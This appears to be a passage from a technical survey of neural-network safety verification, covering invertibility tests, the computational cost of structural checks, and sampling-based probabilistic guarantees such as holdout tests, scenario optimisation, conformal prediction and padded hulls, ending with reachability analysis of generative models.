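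To check invertibility, Liang and colleagues compute the *Jacobian determinant*, a number formed from all the slopes, and use interval arithmetic to show that it is never zero. This shows that the network is invertible near each input, which is enough for the argument about edges, although two distant inputs could still give the same output. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) extends the method to open maps, which need not be invertible. The determinant test doesn't work for ReLU networks, because their slopes jump. Some architectures, such as invertible residual networks, are invertible by design and need no test.

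### When the network folds the input set

The edge of the input set isn't enough if the network folds the set onto itself. For example, the network that maps (x, y) to (|x|, y), with both inputs running from −1 to 1, folds the square along the line x = 0. This line becomes the left side of the output set, but only its two ends are on the edge of the square, so the rest of that side comes from inputs inside the square.

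Suppose an output is unsafe when its first coordinate is below 0.1 and its second is between −0.5 and 0.5. Every input on the edge of the square gives a safe output, because the output's first coordinate is 1 or its second is −1 or 1. But the input (0, 0) gives the output (0, 0), which is unsafe.

Liang and colleagues found the same problem in a network with seven hidden tanh neurons. They divided its input square into 40,000 cells and used the determinant test to prove that the network is invertible on 31,473 of them. The interiors of those cells can't produce the edge of the output set, so only the other 8,527 cells and the edge of the square need output bounds. But all 40,000 cells had to be tested, so the method saves time only if the tests take less time than the bounds they replace.

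### The cost of establishing the structure

In each of these cases, the guarantee comes from the structure, and establishing that structure can take far more computation than the runs. Yarbrough and colleagues show this for deciding whether a ReLU network is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in a region. The check takes one run per corner if the corners of all the linear regions are known. Otherwise, the problem is coNP-complete, so in the worst case finding the corners accounts for nearly all the difficulty.

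Stargalla and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region, but that counting the regions is intractable in general. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. A designer can avoid some of these checks by building the required structure into the network, for example with non-negative weights or invertible layers, but this limits the functions the network can represent.

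## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Random runs can bound the share of a network's inputs that are unsafe, though they can't show that every input is safe. Suppose a share ε of the inputs produces unsafe outputs. One random run avoids those inputs with probability 1 − ε, so N independent runs all avoid them with probability (1 − ε)^N. This is below 5 per cent whenever ε is larger than about 3/N. If N runs find no violation, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the unsafe share is at most about 3/N.

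For the 5,000 runs of the robot arm, the limit is about 0.06 per cent. This share is a probability under the distribution that produced the test inputs, so it equals a share of the input set's area only if that distribution is uniform.

On the spike network, 0.8 per cent of the inputs produce an output above 0.8, which counts as a violation. If ten random runs produce no violation, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 26 per cent of the inputs cause one. (For N runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is below 3/N.) This limit is correct but not very informative. It takes 373 random runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation.

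### Two separate probabilities

In the robot arm's result, 0.06 per cent is the upper limit on the chance that the next random input is unsafe, and 95 per cent is the confidence in that limit, based on the runs already made. If more than 0.06 per cent of inputs were unsafe, 5,000 random runs would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no unsafe inputs.

Papers call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the share of inputs that the guarantee may miss, and "probably" refers to the chance that the sample was misleading. Neither number is the probability that the network is safe, because a network with one tiny unsafe region is unsafe even if that region's share of the inputs is well below the limit.

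Increasing confidence takes fewer extra runs than reducing the share of outputs that the estimated set may miss. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on this share of ln(1/β)/N after N runs without a violation, where β is the chance that the bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Seven times as many runs can cut β from 5 per cent to one in a billion while the bound stays the same. If β is held fixed instead, those runs make the bound only seven times smaller.

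### Testing an estimate on fresh runs

The same reasoning applies to any estimate of the output set, however someone obtained it. In the *holdout method*, we fix the estimate, make M new random runs, and count how many outputs fall outside it. If k do, the missed share is at most the largest e for which

Σ C(M, j) eʲ(1 − e)^(M−j) ≥ β, summing over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer misses when the true share of misses is e. For example, one miss in 5,000 runs raises the 95 per cent limit on e from 0.06 to 0.095 per cent.

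The runs used for checking have to be new because an estimate usually fits the runs used to build it. Dietrich and colleagues tested how to divide 3,000 simulations of a chaotic oscillator between building the estimate and checking it, with β at one in a billion. An even split gave an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the missed share. With only ten runs for building, the estimate was poor and the limit was 78 per cent. With only ten for checking, the limit was 87 per cent. An older method that used all 3,000 runs for both purposes gave a limit of 3.5 per cent, but it took 22 minutes, compared with 10 to 15 seconds for the splits, because it had to rebuild the estimate after removing each run in turn.

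### Boxes around the sampled outputs

Some shapes are simple enough that the same runs can both build the estimate and support the guarantee. The smallest box around N sampled outputs is one of them. With n outputs, the box has 2n sides. For each side, consider the most extreme outputs in that direction, with a total probability of ε/(2n). If at least one run lands in each of these 2n groups, the box misses at most ε in total. The chance that some group stays empty is at most 2n(1 − ε/(2n))^N, which is below β if

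N ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/β).

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, credit this bound to Devonport and Arcak.

*Scenario optimisation* gives a better count for the same box. It covers any estimate that we get by choosing d numbers to make a set as small as possible while still containing all the runs, provided the problem is convex. A box has d = 2n such numbers, the lower and upper limit of each output. At most d of the runs determine the solution, and the chance that it misses more than ε is at most

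Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summing over i from 0 to d − 1.

*Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems* (2023) gives a simpler sufficient condition, εN ≥ 1.58 × (ln(1/β) + d).

For a network with two outputs, guaranteeing with 95 per cent confidence that the box misses at most 1 per cent of the output probability requires 1,753 runs under the Devonport–Arcak bound, 1,107 under the simple scenario condition, and 773 under the full scenario formula. All three apply to the same box, so the difference comes entirely from the proofs.

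### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reduces each run to a single number, called its score. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe this version for neural networks:

1. Run the network on some training inputs. For each output k, record the average c_k and the largest deviation from it, τ_k.
2. Run the network on m new random inputs. The score of each run is the largest value of |y_k − c_k|/τ_k over all its outputs.
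3. Sort the scores and let R be the ℓ-th smallest. The estimate is the box in which each output lies between c_k − τ_kR and c_k + τ_kR.

The box misses more than ε only if at most m − ℓ of the runs had scores in the top ε of the distribution. The chance of that is

Σ C(m, j) εʲ(1 − ε)^(m−j), summing over j from 0 to m − ℓ.

The number of outputs doesn't appear, because each run has one score however many outputs the network has. If R is the second-largest score, the example above takes 473 runs plus the training runs.

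Many conformal results give a weaker guarantee than this, limiting only the average missed share over repetitions of the whole procedure. With 99 runs and the largest score as the threshold, the average missed share is 1 per cent, but any one repetition has a 37 per cent chance of missing more than that.

Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation are closely related. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out that both can keep the smallest scores and discard the rest. The rule they give for matching the two methods' settings doesn't work, because at any useful confidence it requires discarding a negative number of runs. However, when a scenario problem has one adjustable number and the user discards k runs, its exact formula is the conformal one with ℓ = m − k.

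They also found an error in earlier work, which had counted the misses and used that count to set the conformal error rate, although the rate has to be fixed in advance. A valid correction must allow for every count that could have occurred. In their test with 1,500 runs, this correction gave a limit of 2.8 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the holdout method. They recommend the holdout method when the aim is a tight limit with few assumptions.

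### Surrogates

A box can fit the output set poorly when the outputs vary together. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a *surrogate*, a second function whose output set is easier to bound. They apply conformal prediction to the difference between the network and the surrogate, then widen the surrogate's output set by the resulting box. If the surrogate is accurate, the differences are small, so the set needs little widening.

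In earlier work, the surrogate was a small ReLU network that had to be trained and then verified with an exact tool, which ran out of time or memory on large image perturbations. The 2025 version avoids both steps. It takes the convex hull of sampled outputs, and its surrogate runs the original network and moves any output outside the hull to the nearest point in the hull. The surrogate's outputs can't leave the hull, so they don't need to be verified.

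The result is a hull enlarged by a margin that comes from further simulation runs instead of a Lipschitz constant. The enlarged hull therefore covers most of the outputs but is not guaranteed to cover the rest.

### Hulls with a guaranteed margin

The hull method in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* had no error bound for a finite number of runs. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) provides one by assuming a Lipschitz constant and padding the hull by a fixed margin. With high probability, the padded hull contains every output, which is a stronger guarantee than containing 99 per cent of them.

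Suppose the input set is a square of side 1, L is 1 under the Euclidean norm, and the margin is 0.02. Suppose also that the edge of the output set comes from the edge of the square, as it does for invertible networks. The square's edge divides into 200 pieces of length 0.02. If random sampling along the edge puts at least one input in every piece, every point on the edge is within 0.02 of a sampled input, so the padded hull contains the whole output set. The chance that some piece stays empty after N runs is at most 200 × 0.995^N, which falls below 5 per cent at 1,655 runs. Running the network on 100 evenly spaced inputs along the edge gives the same result with certainty.

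The number of runs depends heavily on L. If L is 50, the pieces have to be 50 times shorter, and the same calculation requires about 122,000 runs.

Lew and colleagues tested the padded hull on a small ReLU network that controls a system with two state variables, and compared it with a method that bounds the network's layers. The bounding method gave looser sets, even after it split the starting set into 16 pieces, and the gap widened over nine time steps. They also used padded hulls to steer a floating robot of uncertain mass around obstacles, recomputing the hulls ten times a second from 1,000 samples. A controller that ignored the uncertainty hit an obstacle.

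Smoothness can reduce the error further. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove that the hull's error is at most

½(L/r + H)δ²,

where δ is the largest distance from an edge input to the nearest run, r is the radius of a ball that can roll along the edge on both sides, and H is a Lipschitz constant for the function's slopes. For a disc of radius 1 and a function that returns its input unchanged, 32 evenly spaced runs give δ just under 0.1. The bound is then about 0.005, while the ordinary Lipschitz argument gives 0.1. But the theorem excludes boxes, which have corners, and ReLU networks, whose slopes jump. It also requires that small changes to the input can move the output in every direction.

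### The sample sizes side by side

For the network with two inputs and two outputs, at 95 per cent confidence, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Random runs | What the runs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout test with no misses | 299 | An existing estimate misses at most 1 per cent |
| Conformal box, second-largest score | 473, plus training runs | The box misses at most 1 per cent |
| Smallest box, full scenario formula | 773 | The box misses at most 1 per cent |
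| Smallest box, simple scenario condition | 1,107 | The box misses at most 1 per cent |
| Smallest box, Devonport–Arcak bound | 1,753 | The box misses at most 1 per cent |
| Hull padded by 0.02, with L = 1 | 1,655 | The padded hull contains every output |

The padded hull needs few runs, but it depends on a small Lipschitz constant and on the assumption about edges. It also fills any holes in the output set and joins separate pieces, as Liu and colleagues point out. Padding each sampled output separately would preserve the larger holes and gaps, but the runs would then have to cover the whole square instead of just its edge. By the same argument, that takes about 58,000 random runs.

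### What a small missed share can hide

The guarantees in the other five rows limit the probability of a miss but not its size. For example, a three-input version of the spike network takes inputs from 0 to 1 and outputs 0 everywhere except on a bump 1 high and 0.04 wide in each direction. The bump occupies 0.04³ = 0.0064 per cent of the input cube, so the probability that 5,000 uniform runs all miss it is 0.73.

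If the runs miss every input that gives a non-zero output, the 3/N rule correctly limits the share of non-zero outputs to 0.06 per cent. But the output set estimated from the runs is the single point 0, while the true set is [0, 1]. If an output above 0.8 means a collision, the estimate leaves out every collision.

With a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on the share of input points whose outputs fall outside the estimated set also limits how far outside they can fall, but the limit on distance gets looser as the number of input dimensions grows. In a unit cube with d dimensions, a share ε of the points can form a smaller cube of width ε^(1/d), and the output at its centre can be Lε^(1/d)/2 outside the estimated set. For L = 50 and a share of 0.06 per cent, this distance can be 0.015 with one dimension, 2.1 with three, and 12 with ten.

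Dietrich and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for balls. They conclude that making the missed share exactly zero takes about as many runs as removing both probabilities, so there is little reason to remove only one. In both cases, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, in line with the 2026 lower bounds on recovering the set itself. They also argue that turning a sampling result into a certainty is rarely worth the extra runs when someone has good reason to rely on sampling.

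### Networks too large for cells

The argument for accepting a missed share is that the first five sample sizes do not depend on the number of inputs. A network with two outputs needs 773 runs for its box whether it has two inputs or a million, although each run takes longer with more inputs.

Hashemi and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy network with 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers of 100 neurons, and two outputs. Even the coarsest grid would have far too many cells, so they instead made 200,000 random runs and used the third-largest score. By the conformal formula, the chance that the box misses more than 0.01 per cent of outputs is less than one in two million. In a million new runs, the box missed about 13 outputs and the surrogate version about 12, well below the permitted 100. The surrogate's set was also visibly tighter.

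They also analysed networks that label every pixel of an image. One has 12.5 million parameters and labels street scenes of 720 by 960 pixels. With 8,000 runs per image, they obtained output sets that cover 99.9 per cent of random perturbations with 99.7 per cent confidence, in 18 minutes on average.

However, a high-dimensional guarantee can cover almost all the inputs and very little of the output set. Suppose a network returns the average of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Its output set is [0, 1]. But if the pixels are independent and uniform, bright and dark pixels nearly cancel out, and 99.99 per cent of the outputs lie between 0.46 and 0.54. A set that covers only this range satisfies a guarantee at that probability, although a completely black image gives 0. The function is smooth and has no hidden spike, but uniform sampling almost never produces an image that is mostly dark or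 mostly bright.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

A limit on the missed share holds only for inputs from the distribution that supplied the runs. If no region is more than c times as likely in use as it was in testing, the limit rises by at most a factor of c. For example, suppose both angles were uniform between 60 and 120 degrees in the 5,000 robot arm runs, but are uniform between 75 and 105 in use. The new square has a quarter of the area, so each part of it is four times as likely as before, and the limit rises from 0.06 to 0.24 per cent.

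If an attacker chooses the input, c is infinite. This matters when comparing conformal prediction with *randomised smoothing*, which adds noise to an image many times and takes the most common label for each pixel. On one set of street scenes, at the largest perturbation tested, two smoothing methods left 28 and 39 per cent of pixels undecided, while the conformal method left 0.08 per cent.

The two guarantees aren't equivalent, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. Smoothing covers every perturbation up to the given size, but only for the smoothed network. The conformal result covers the original network, but only for 99 per cent of uniformly drawn perturbations, and an attacker would look for one in the remaining 1 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a variant called robust conformal inference, which allows for some change in the distribution, but leave it to future work.

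The runs must also be independent. Five thousand consecutive frames from one camera may show nearly the same scene, and the 3/N rule would then give a much tighter bound than the data justify.

### Generative models

Cheng and colleagues apply random runs to models that write text or create images. They ask which values of some measurable property a model can produce in response to a user's requests. One such property is the formality of a story, which a separate program scores from 0 to 1. A model can produce only countably many texts, so a continuous estimate such as a box would contain many values that never occur. They divide the scores into K bins instead and look for every bin that has a probability of at least p. With confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to make

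max(K, ln(K/δ)/ln(1/(1 − p)))

independent runs. With ten bins, p = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is 528. The formula contains nothing about the model's size or design.

The second part of the method tests whether a model can reach the same values from different opening messages. It samples several openings, estimates the reachable bins for each, and keeps only the bins that appear for every opening. None of the three small language models tested could produce the full range of formality within five turns when the user gave no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90 per cent of openings, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. When the researchers asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects, the best model was typically off by about 3.5 objects.

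The number of runs required can still grow exponentially with the number of properties, because the formula requires at least one run per bin. Ten bins for each of six properties make a million combinations. Cheng and colleagues say that real outputs may occupy far fewer combinations, and recommend coarse divisions such as "safe" and "unsafe". With those two bins, p = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, 368 runs are enough.

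The threshold p applies to each bin separately, so the ignored bins can have a combined probability well above p. With ten bins, nine could each have a probability just under 1 per cent, for a total of almost 9 per cent. The theorem shows only that a value missing from the estimate lies in a bin with probability below p under the sampled requests, so the paper's claim that such a value is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ is too strong.

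The difference matters for safety because a single unusual prompt may produce a harmful answer. With two bins, finding unsafe answers that occur once in 10,000 requests takes about 37,000 runs. The guarantee also doesn't transfer to a new distribution of requests, as Cheng and colleagues state, so it gives no protection against a user whose prompts are unlike the ones in the test.
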